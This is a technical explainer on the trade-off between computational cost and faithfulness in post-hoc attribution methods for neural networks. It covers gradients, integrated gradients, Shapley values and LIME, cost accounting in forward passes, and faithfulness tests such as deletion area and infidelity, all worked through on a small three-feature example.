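# Cost versus faithfulness in post-hoc explanations of neural networks: how the Pareto frontier is drawn, and why cheap and highly faithful methods are rare

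## Explainers, faithfulness, cost and the Pareto frontier

A post-hoc explainer is a procedure for explaining the outputs of a model that is already trained. Most explainers produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a single output. The features may be pixels in an image classifier, or income and age in a model that scores loan applications. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to design a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) lists decision trees, decision lists and risk scores as examples. Neural networks are rarely that simple, so people usually explain their outputs with a post-hoc method.

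These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. The fastest take one backward pass through the network, the operation that computes gradients during training. Others run the model thousands of times on altered copies of the input. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, report that SHAP, a widely used and computationally demanding explainer, takes around 27 seconds on one 32-by-32-pixel image. They also describe a trade-off between speed and faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes. If that trade-off had no exceptions, no explainer could be both fast and highly faithful.

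### A three-feature example

A very small function is enough to make explainers disagree:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂) + 0.2·x₃

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.2. Measuring a feature's contribution requires some way to represent its absence, so most explainers use a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for absent features. Black or blurred images are common baselines for image models. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0, so the difference to divide among the features is 1.2. An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores sum to exactly this difference.

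The features x₁ and x₂ are redundant because either one alone raises the first term to its maximum of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network with this behaviour to show where simple explainers fail. The third feature, x₃, is weak but always adds 0.2, so an explainer could wrongly rank it above x₁ and x₂. Switching off x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.2, while switching off x₃ alone lowers it only to 1.0.

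### The main families of explainer

Gradient explainers score a feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) treated an image classifier as approximately linear near a given image and computed the derivatives with a single backward pass. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value to estimate how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. On the example, this method gives (0, 0, 0.2), because the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are zero at (1, 1, 1).

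Integrated gradients averages the gradients at points along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by how much each feature changed along that line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and estimated that it takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Completeness is guaranteed only if the average is exact. With two steps, at one quarter and three quarters of the way, the example gets (0.75, 0.75, 0.2). These scores rank the features correctly but sum to 1.7, whereas the exact integral gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which sums to 1.2.

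*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce stacks of spatial feature maps. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each map in the last convolutional layer and averages that gradient into one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards the negative values. This produces a coarse heatmap (14 by 14 cells for two of the networks in the paper) from one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

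Relevance propagation divides the output value among the units that fed into it, working backwards through the network layer by layer. In its original form it may add little to gradient times input. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed that its rules reduce to that product when every activation function is piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. Their own method, DeepLIFT, propagates the difference between each unit's activation on the input and its activation on the baseline. For the example written as a network with a single ReLU (a unit that turns negative values into zero), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) in one backward pass. So an explainer that takes little compute is not necessarily unfaithful. But the same rule does badly on min(x₁, x₂), where it gives all the credit to the smaller input.

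Several families of methods change the input and record how the output changes, without needing access to the network's internals. Leave-one-out occlusion replaces a single feature, or a patch of an image, with its baseline value and scores it by the drop in output. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the patch version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). On the example, leave-one-out again gives (0, 0, 0.2), since either x₁ or x₂ alone keeps the first term at its maximum. RISE hides many random sets of features and scores each feature by the average output over the trials that left it visible. LIME also hides random sets, but fits a small linear model to the outputs, with more weight on trials close to the original input, and uses the coefficients as scores.

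Shapley estimators come from cooperative game theory. A coalition is a set of features that keep their actual values while the others take their baseline values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. In the example, whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5; x₃ adds 0.2 in every order. Three features have only eight coalitions, but the number doubles with each new feature. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Past that point, estimators such as KernelSHAP use a sample of coalitions.

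Greedy search adds or removes features step by step, trying the available moves at each step and keeping the best. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) includes one such method, Sufficient Input Subsets, in its comparison. The method works backwards to find features that are enough to keep the prediction above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, the example would end with x₁ alone or x₂ alone, depending on how the search breaks the tie.

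Finally, an amortised explainer is a second network trained in advance to output attributions in one pass, so most of the computation happens before the first explanation. *DeepFaith* (2025) describes a recent one that is trained on the attributions of several existing explainers, together with an objective for faithfulness. Once trained, it doesn't need access to the model it explains.

| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum of scores |
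|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, two midpoint steps | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Leave-one-out is not wrong just because it differs from the Shapley row. It accurately measures what happens when one feature is removed on its own, though it is a poor guide to x₁ and x₂ as a pair. Attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). They regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison. Exact methods can disagree even with a fixed baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit while Shapley values split it evenly, and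 they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Distance from the Shapley values is therefore one possible measure of faithfulness, and anyone who uses it has to say so.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

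One cannot measure faithfulness by checking whether explanations help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with it because the odd highlights would alert them to the wrong predictions, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached any of its predictions. Asking people to rate explanations also fails, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

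The same confusion affects benchmarks that score a heatmap higher for falling inside a human-drawn box around the object, because a classifier may well use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly. A box-based score would count the leaf pixels as mistakes even if the network relied on them.

Boggust and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not a productive goal, since any readable summary of a network has to discard information. They would rather compare explainers on nine dimensions, including computational cost. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful explanation, but concluded only that researchers should grade faithfulness instead of passing or failing methods on it. The graded view is the workable one for weighing faithfulness against cost,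 because a grade can be plotted on an axis.

### Dominance, the frontier and the target region

Once each candidate has a cost and a faithfulness score, it becomes a point on a plot. A candidate is a method together with its settings, so integrated gradients with 20 steps and integrated gradients with 300 steps are two candidates. Write c for cost and q for faithfulness, with higher q better. Candidate A dominates candidate B when

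c(A) ≤ c(B) and q(A) ≥ q(B), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Someone who cares only about cost and faithfulness has no reason to pick a candidate outside it.

For the input in the three-feature example, gradient times input narrowly dominates leave-one-out. The two methods give identical scores, so they must do equally well on any test that depends only on the scores. But leave-one-out needs four runs of the model, one with every feature present and three with a feature missing, while computing a gradient takes about as much compute as three runs.

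On real networks, methods that use more compute can be less faithful. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) reports compute in forward-equivalent passes, where one pass is the compute needed for an ordinary run of the model. The gradient took about 2.5 passes, occlusion 46, integrated gradients 91 and a method named TIMING 148. Occlusion was the most faithful of the four, so it dominates integrated gradients and TIMING, which used more compute. The gradient stays on the frontier because it used the least.

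Every finite set of candidates has a frontier. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), which uses the same definitions to compare language models, proves this by noting that a chain of dominance cannot go on forever in a finite set. More concretely, the candidate with the lowest cost, or the most faithful of those tied for lowest, is always on the frontier, because anything that dominated it would need a lower cost, or the same cost and higher faithfulness. Finding a frontier in a set of measurements is therefore not a discovery. It does not establish a trade-off either, since a method with both the lowest cost and the highest faithfulness would be the whole frontier by itself.

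When a frontier contains several methods, it does not establish which one is best. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), which concerns data anonymisation, suggests setting a limit on one axis and choosing the frontier method that does best on the other. Setting limits on both axes defines a target region, the part of the plot below a stated cost and above a stated faithfulness. Whether this region is empty is an empirical question, unlike whether a frontier exists.

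The claim that few methods combine low compute with high faithfulness depends first on where the thresholds are set. If the faithfulness threshold in the time-series comparison is set just below occlusion's score, only occlusion meets it, and the other three methods are excluded. No method then qualifies under a compute limit of 10 passes, but occlusion qualifies under a limit of 50.

Whether the region is empty also depends on which methods count as candidates. The forecaster in that study produces a mask with each forecast, with no extra computation, and the mask scored higher than all four post-hoc methods. If the mask counts, the region is not empty at either limit. But the mask is not post-hoc. The forecaster was designed to produce it, so it doesn't help someone whose network is already trained. Built-in explanations aren't always good, either. Two other forecasters in the study also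 produce explanations with almost no extra computation, and their fidelity scores were negative. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that many supposedly interpretable designs were later found not to give faithful explanations.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two explanation methods. A removal test removes features in order of their scores and measures the output after each removal. In the three-feature example, gradient times input ranks x₃ first, and removing it lowers the output to 1.0. Shapley values rank x₁ or x₂ first, and removing either leaves the output at 1.2. After two removals, the output is 1.0 for gradient times input and 0.2 for Shapley values. Gradient times input would therefore do better in a test that stopped after one removal, but Shapley values would do better in one that used only the output after two.

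Anyone claiming the region is empty therefore needs to state the thresholds, the candidates and the test. One method inside the region refutes the claim, but any number of methods outside it can't show what an untried method, or an untried setting of a familiar one, would do. Among measured candidates, checking the frontier is enough, because anything that dominates a method inside the region is also inside it. Untried settings are easier to rule out than untried methods. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends plotting each method across its range of settings, partly to answer the suspicion that a single point was chosen because it was flattering. With one point per method, a region can look empty only because nobody plotted the setting that falls in it.

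## Measuring what an explanation costs

Plotting an explainer on the cost axis requires a unit. The number of model runs is a good start because it follows from the method's definition and is the same on every machine. By convention, computing a gradient counts as three runs, or forward-equivalent passes.

### Cost by family

Computing a gradient takes three passes, regardless of the number of features n. Integrated gradients with m steps computes m gradients, so it takes 3m passes. Leave-one-out takes n + 1 passes, one of them on the intact input. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on N altered copies of the input, where the user picks N. LIME and KernelSHAP then also solve a regression.

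Plain greedy search tries n moves at the first step, n − 1 at the second and so on, up to n(n + 1)/2 in total. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the n features. Each output can be reused for every feature, so 2ⁿ runs are enough for all n scores.

| Method | Forward-equivalent passes | Three-feature example | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 3 |
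| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 4 | 101 |
| Integrated gradients | 3m | 6 (m = 2) | 150 (m = 50) |
| RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | N, plus any regression | N | N |
| Greedy search | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 6 | 5,050 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 8 | about 10³⁰ |

The difference in compute between the methods is too small to matter in the three-feature example, but at 100 features, leave-one-out takes over 30 times as much compute as a gradient.

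The user partly decides what counts as a feature. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) divide photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 50 regions of neighbouring pixels. Leave-one-out would take 51 passes on the regions and 50,177 on the individual pixels. Greedy search would take 1,275 and about 1.26 billion. The gradient takes three passes either way, though only the pixel version gives a score for each pixel.

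The amount of compute also depends on a method's settings. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), which concerns predictions of how long an engine will last, uses 24 steps for integrated gradients. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses 50, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 100 in one configuration and 300 in another. The same method therefore takes anywhere from 72 to 900 passes. In the last paper, the 100-step and 300-step versions got almost identical scores despite the 600-pass difference.

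The amount of computation multiplies when one method runs inside another. *Uncertainty Gating* also averages integrated gradients over 50 noisy copies of the input. At 50 steps per copy, that takes 2,500 gradients, or 7,500 passes. The same study runs KernelSHAP with 100 background samples, which are real inputs used to fill in the absent features. The software averages the model's output over all 100 samples for each coalition, so 500 coalitions would take 50,000 runs of the model.

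### Why one backward pass is enough

Computing a gradient takes the same amount of computation for three features as for 50,000, even though the gradient contains a separate derivative for each feature. This is because of the order in which backpropagation does the calculations.

A network is a sequence of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The forward pass carries them out and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse. For each intermediate value, it keeps a running total of how much the output would change per unit change in that value. The total for the output starts at 1. At each operation, the backward pass multiplies the result's total by the operation's derivative with respect to each input, and adds each product to that input's total. When it reaches the features, their totals are the output's partial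 derivatives with respect to them.

In the earlier three-feature example, the first of the two integrated gradients steps was at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The forward pass there computes 1.5·0.25 + 1.5·0.25 = 0.75, which is below the cap of 1, so the derivative of the capped term is 1. A single backward pass multiplies that derivative by 1.5 for x₁ and x₂ and separately gives x₃ a derivative of 0.2, producing the full gradient (1.5, 1.5, 0.2).

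The backward pass adds little work per operation. Computing the product a·b takes one operation. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are b and a, which are already in memory. The backward pass therefore needs only two multiplications and two additions to update the gradient totals for a and b, bringing the count to five. An exponential takes three operations, because its derivative equals its value and it has only one input.

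Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, prove that five is the worst case for programs built from additions, multiplications, reciprocals, exponentials, logarithms and ReLUs, if every operation counts equally. Baur and Strassen had proved the same bound in 1983 for functions that use only ordinary arithmetic. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it would if one differentiated in the forward direction, because every intermediate value would then need a separate derivative for each input.

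In real networks, computing a gradient takes less computation than five forward passes because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer needs one matrix product to run and another to pass derivatives back to its inputs, which suggests a total of about two forward passes. Training needs a third product for the derivatives with respect to the weights. An explanation method doesn't need these weight derivatives, but software may compute them anyway, so three passes is a slightly pessimistic estimate. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), computing a gradient on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.63 seconds, about twice the 0.31 seconds for reading the attention weights, which requires only a forward pass.

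A backward pass gives the gradient of only one output. Explaining all 1,000 class scores of an image classifier therefore takes 1,000 backward passes, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect on every class with the same n + 1 runs it needs for one.

### Where the units disagree

Counting passes works well when nearly all the computation happens inside the model and the hardware handles every pass alike. The time-series comparison in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* nearly meets these conditions. It ran integrated gradients with 32 steps and TIMING with 50, so the formula predicts 96 and 150 passes, against the 91 and 148 measured on a GPU. The formula is less accurate for occlusion, which needed one forward pass for each of 56 hidden patches but took only as long as 46 ordinary passes. This is probably because of batching, which runs several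 altered inputs through the model together.

Batching helps only when the inputs are known in advance. Leave-one-out, RISE, LIME and integrated gradients can prepare their inputs before the first run, so with enough hardware the explanation could take little longer than one pass or one gradient computation. Greedy search can batch the moves within a step, but it can't begin the next step until the best move has been found. Two methods that use the same number of model runs can therefore have very different running times.

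Memory limits batch size. Computing gradients takes more memory than just running the model, because the backward pass needs intermediate values that an ordinary run can discard after their last use. A device that can run a model may therefore not have enough memory to compute its gradients.

Researchers usually propose to measure how many seconds an explanation takes, which is also what people experience. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Execution time, with 34 references, is the only group that addresses efficiency, whereas 18 groups directly address fidelity. But execution time depends on the computer and the code as well as the method. The same gradient computation took 0.81 seconds on Mistral-7B and 0.63 seconds on the Llama model, even though Mistral-7B has fewer parameters.

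*Green AI* (2019) proposes counting arithmetic by assigning an amount of work to each addition and multiplication and adding up the amounts for the whole computation. The count doesn't depend on the machine, and unlike a count of passes through the model, it can include arithmetic outside the model. But it leaves out the time that hardware spends moving data or sitting idle.

Energy figures are often calculated from runtime. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) tested a technique that uses a diffusion model to make explanations more robust, and found that it raised runtime and emissions more than tenfold in some cases. The replicators calculated emissions from runtime, using the average carbon intensity of Dutch electricity. They also report that the diffusion code processed one image at a time, which under-used the GPU and lengthened the runs. Some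 of the increase may therefore come from the code rather than the technique.

Small devices may have to get explanations from a server. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) therefore defines cost as a weighted sum of computing time and communication time, with weights that depend on whether speed or power matters more. Under this definition, a method that needs one pass on the server could have a higher cost than one that needs ten on the device.

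The disagreement is sharpest for a model that is available only through a paid API. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with default settings, SHAP requires 500 extra calls to explain one prediction and LIME requires 5,000. A gradient, the lowest-cost item in the table above, can't be computed at all because the API doesn't give access to the weights.

### Work outside the model

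Chugh and colleagues provide a good test of how much a count of model runs can miss. They timed several relatives of LIME on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which is not a neural network and runs very quickly. They used a 24-core processor and averaged over five inputs with five repeats each. These are the mean seconds per explanation for six of the nine methods:

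| Method | 50 samples | 100 samples | 200 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLIME | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| US-LIME | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.714 | 1.653 |
| EAGLE | 0.651 | 1.386 | 3.195 | 8.160 |
| BayesLIME | 1.047 | 2.520 | 5.189 | 14.562 |
| UnRAvEL | 68.420 | 73.026 | 85.330 | 102.286 |

At 500 samples, BayesLIME took about 129 times as long as LIME. LIME fits its regression once, whereas BayesLIME repeatedly selects new samples for which its current regression's predictions are most uncertain, then refits after adding them. Chugh and colleagues' method, EAGLE, works similarly, starting with 10 samples and scoring 1,000 candidates to choose each further batch of 10. The scoring uses only the regression, so it doesn't add to the count of model runs. Smaller batches probably also account for some of the time difference, since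 calling a model 50 times with 10 inputs is usually slower than calling it once with 500.

UnRAvEL's time is mostly overhead, since ten times as many samples made it only 1.5 times slower. US-LIME may run the model more times than the sample count in the table, because it needs the model's class probabilities to find samples near the decision boundary.

These ratios would shrink with a slower model. BayesLIME takes about 14.4 seconds longer than LIME per 500 samples, or 29 milliseconds per sample. If each call took a full second and the calls ran one after another, LIME would need about 500 seconds and BayesLIME about 515, a difference of 3%. Careful sampling could then save more time than it adds. On COMPAS, EAGLE needed 390 samples to narrow its regression's uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500, though a more certain regression isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation. Making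 110 fewer calls would save nearly two minutes if each took a second, but it saves almost nothing with the random forest.

Some gradient methods also require computation outside the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its method's complexity as O(D^1.5 + M·C), where D is the number of input dimensions, M the number of steps and C the number of operations in a backward pass. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, D^1.5 is about 11 million, which is small beside the billions of operations in one pass of a large image classifier. The number of gradients is therefore a fair measure of this method's computation.

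### Latency, throughput and one-time costs

Latency is how long one person waits for one explanation, and throughput is how many explanations a system finishes per hour. A system that explains many inputs together can have high throughput and still have high latency. Dynamask, which the time-series study also tested, searches for a mask by running 500 optimisation steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, on a whole batch of inputs. Dividing the total time by the batch size can give a modest time per explanation, but nobody gets a result until all 500 steps are done. That delay is acceptable for a bank that audits last month's loan decisions overnight, but probably not for a loan officer with an applicant at the desk.

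One-time computation needs to be counted separately. If preparation takes T and each explanation then takes c, K explanations take T + K·c in total, or an average of c + T/K each. For ordinary gradients, T is close to zero. For an amortised explainer, T includes all the training, which saves computation overall only if K is large enough. Chuang and colleagues report that CoRTX, an amortised explainer, takes 0.00015 seconds per explanation on census data with 13 features, against 0.99 seconds for SHAP. These are deployment times, so they exclude T.

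The Rule of Thumb method is a more extreme case. It fits one additive model to predictions the system has already made, so it needs no extra API calls. Rawal and colleagues calculate that, in the long run, it can produce 13 million further explanations in the time SHAP takes to produce one. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Rule of Thumb scores measure how much knowing a feature's value helps to predict the output, while SHAP scores measure how the output changes when the feature does.

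Tuning requires one-time compute that is easy to overlook. *Green AI* breaks the compute for a result into the compute per example, the number of examples and the number of experiments. In the time-series study, TIMING's fidelity score on each dataset was the best of three configurations. Getting that score on new data would require running and evaluating all three, but the reported 148 passes cover only one explanation.

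### What a cost report should state

A report of the compute an explanation takes should start with the number of forward passes and the number of gradients, listed separately so that readers can apply their own conversion. It should also list the settings that determine these numbers, including the number of features, steps, samples and background inputs, so that readers can estimate the compute for a different model.

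A paper that reports timings should also give the model, the hardware, the batch size and the spread over repeated runs, and state whether the timings measure latency or throughput. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* reports 0.17 GPU-hours for 500 images at a batch size of 1, which is a latency of about 1.2 seconds per image. Time spent outside the model should be listed separately because it won't grow with a larger network. Training and tuning time should also be listed separately, with the number of explanations it is spread over. Peak memory matters whenever a method uses gradients or large batches, and for a model behind an API, the paper should give the number of calls and the price on a stated date.

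## Measuring how faithful an explanation is

Researchers can measure how much compute an explainer uses by counting model runs. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there are no known correct scores to compare an attribution with. Researchers therefore mostly test it indirectly, by altering the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the scores would suggest. The tests differ in how the input is altered and what counts as success.

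### Deletion and insertion area

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two removal tests that many later papers use. Deletion removes features from the highest score down until only the baseline is left. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. The result of each test is the area under its curve of outputs. If D₀ is the original output, Dₖ is the output after k deletions and n is the number of features, the trapezoid rule gives

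deletion area = (D₀/2 + D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁ + Dₙ/2) / n

Insertion area uses the same formula, with the outputs after each restoration in place of the D values. A low deletion area and a high insertion area are good because they mean the output fell early during deletion and recovered early during insertion.

In the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, so these three orders cover every case:

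| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.667 | 0, 1, 1, 1.2 | 0.867 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.867 | 0, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.667 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.2, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.933 | 0, 1, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.933 |

The deletion area for the first row is (0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.667. Shapley values produce the order in that row, and gradient times input produces the order in the second. Earlier, which method did better depended on whether the test stopped after one removal or two. The area uses every step, and the Shapley order does better on both areas.

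Insertion and deletion still conflict when every step is used. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ is the best on insertion and the worst on deletion. Once x₁ is restored, x₂ adds nothing, so restoring x₃ next is the fastest way to reach the full output. During deletion, the same order removes x₂ last, and x₂ by itself keeps the first term at its maximum until then. A greedy search that always restored the most useful remaining feature would find this order.

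The numbers in the first two rows swap places because, with a single baseline, deleting features in one order produces the same inputs as restoring them in the reverse order. The deletion area for any order therefore equals the insertion area for the reverse order.

Both areas depend only on the ranking. An explainer could multiply its top score by a hundred and get the same result.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

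For text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests of a selected set of words R, where f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the selected words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. When an explainer scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute each measure for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

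The same subtraction works for the running example, although its output isn't a probability. Selecting x₁ and x₂ gives a comprehensiveness of 1.0 and a sufficiency of 0.2. Selecting x₁ and x₃ gives 0.2 and 0. The redundant pair scores better on comprehensiveness because removing both members lowers the output the most, while one member of the pair plus x₃ scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better.

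DeYoung and colleagues' own results were similar on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Attention weights did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 versus 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 versus 0.487, where lower is better).

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Some tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. *Infidelity* is the expected squared gap between the output change that the scores predict and the change that occurs. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced it. For a random perturbation I, which the test subtracts from the input, and a vector of scores φ,

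infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation. The researcher's choice of perturbation distribution largely determines which explanation scores best. The same paper shows that many existing explanations are optimal for infidelity under some particular perturbation. Leave-one-out, for instance, is optimal if every perturbation sets exactly one feature to its baseline.

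Faithfulness correlation uses random feature sets S of one fixed size. It is the correlation, across those sets, between the drop in output and the total score of the removed features:

faithfulness correlation = corr(f(x) − f(x without S), sum of φⱼ over j in S)

Higher values are better. Because the measure is a correlation, doubling every score leaves it unchanged, but would usually make infidelity worse. Two-step integrated gradients still has a correlation of 1 on pairs of features, even though its scores for the example add up to too much.

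### Error against exact Shapley values

If a problem is small enough for exact Shapley values φ*, a researcher can measure an explainer's distance from them directly, for example as the mean squared error:

Shapley error = (1/n) · Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)²

φᵢ* = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S with i) − v(S)), summed over all coalitions S that leave out i

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Explainers score better on this measure if they divide credit for joint effects as Shapley values do, and the measure penalises errors of scale. It is the natural way to check a Shapley estimator such as KernelSHAP.

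Exact Shapley values depend on how a feature's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey distinguish filling in absent features from a reference, which may be a single input or a whole distribution, from averaging over inputs that are consistent with the features still present. The two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 half of the time and both 1 otherwise. At (1, 1), filling in absent features from random data gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0). Averaging over consistent inputs gives (0.25, 0.25), so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it, because the value of x₂ determines the value of x₁. An explainer can therefore have zero error against one set of exact values and a substantial error against the other.

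### Why the tests disagree

The table shows the results of these tests for two attributions of the running example. The first is the attribution that gradient times input and leave-one-out both produce, and the second is the Shapley values.

| Test | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature | 0 | 0.167 |
| Infidelity, removing any non-empty set | 0.286 | 0.143 |
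| Faithfulness correlation, sets of one | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, sets of two | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley error | 0.167 | 0 |

Changing the set size from one to two moves each attribution's correlation from perfect to the worst possible, or the reverse. None of these numbers has any sampling error. The model has an interaction between x₁ and x₂ that appears only when both are missing.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most conflicts between these criteria come from an unfinished definition. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation represents the model's behaviour accurately, but there is no agreed meaning for the list of scores an explanation gives. Someone might use the scores to predict how the output will change, to identify the features it depends on, or to identify the features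 that are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests in a common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which response they count as favourable, and how they combine responses.

They also construct a four-feature model with three attributions, each of which scores best on a different test. The first has an infidelity of 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the other two. The second has the best sufficiency, 13 against 19 and 14. The third has the best comprehensiveness, 19 against 14 and 15. The model is ordinary in that restoring a feature never lowers its output.

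Their main case is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But fixing the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed factor. If the card-use figure were an error in the applicant's file, the notice would not alert the applicant to it.

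Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with x₁ and x₂ in the running example, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the test, and they admit that for lending notices that purpose determines only some of the choices.

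This is a convincing explanation of conflicts such as the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It means that a method can be on the cost-faithfulness frontier under one test and dominated under another, without either plot being wrong. But it doesn't justify every test, because some conflicts come from artefacts that nobody would defend as part of faithfulness.

### Larger masks and insertion area

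One artefact concerns explainers that output a mask, which marks each part of the input as important or unimportant. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, prove that insertion area favours larger masks under certain conditions. Take two masks that cover fractions a₁ and a₂ of the input, with the smaller one inside the larger. Both insertion curves are identical up to a₁. After that, the smaller mask has nothing left to restore except positions it marked as unimportant, so its curve is flat. The larger mask is still restoring positions it marked as important, and its curve keeps rising with a slope of at least σ. Between a₁ and a₂ the gap between the curves contains a triangle, so

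insertion area of larger mask − insertion area of smaller mask ≥ ½ · σ · (a₂ − a₁)²

With σ = 1, masks that cover 10% and 50% of the input differ by at least 0.08. Vasu and colleagues also prove that both masks have the same deletion area if the smaller one covers all the evidence, because the output has then reached its minimum.

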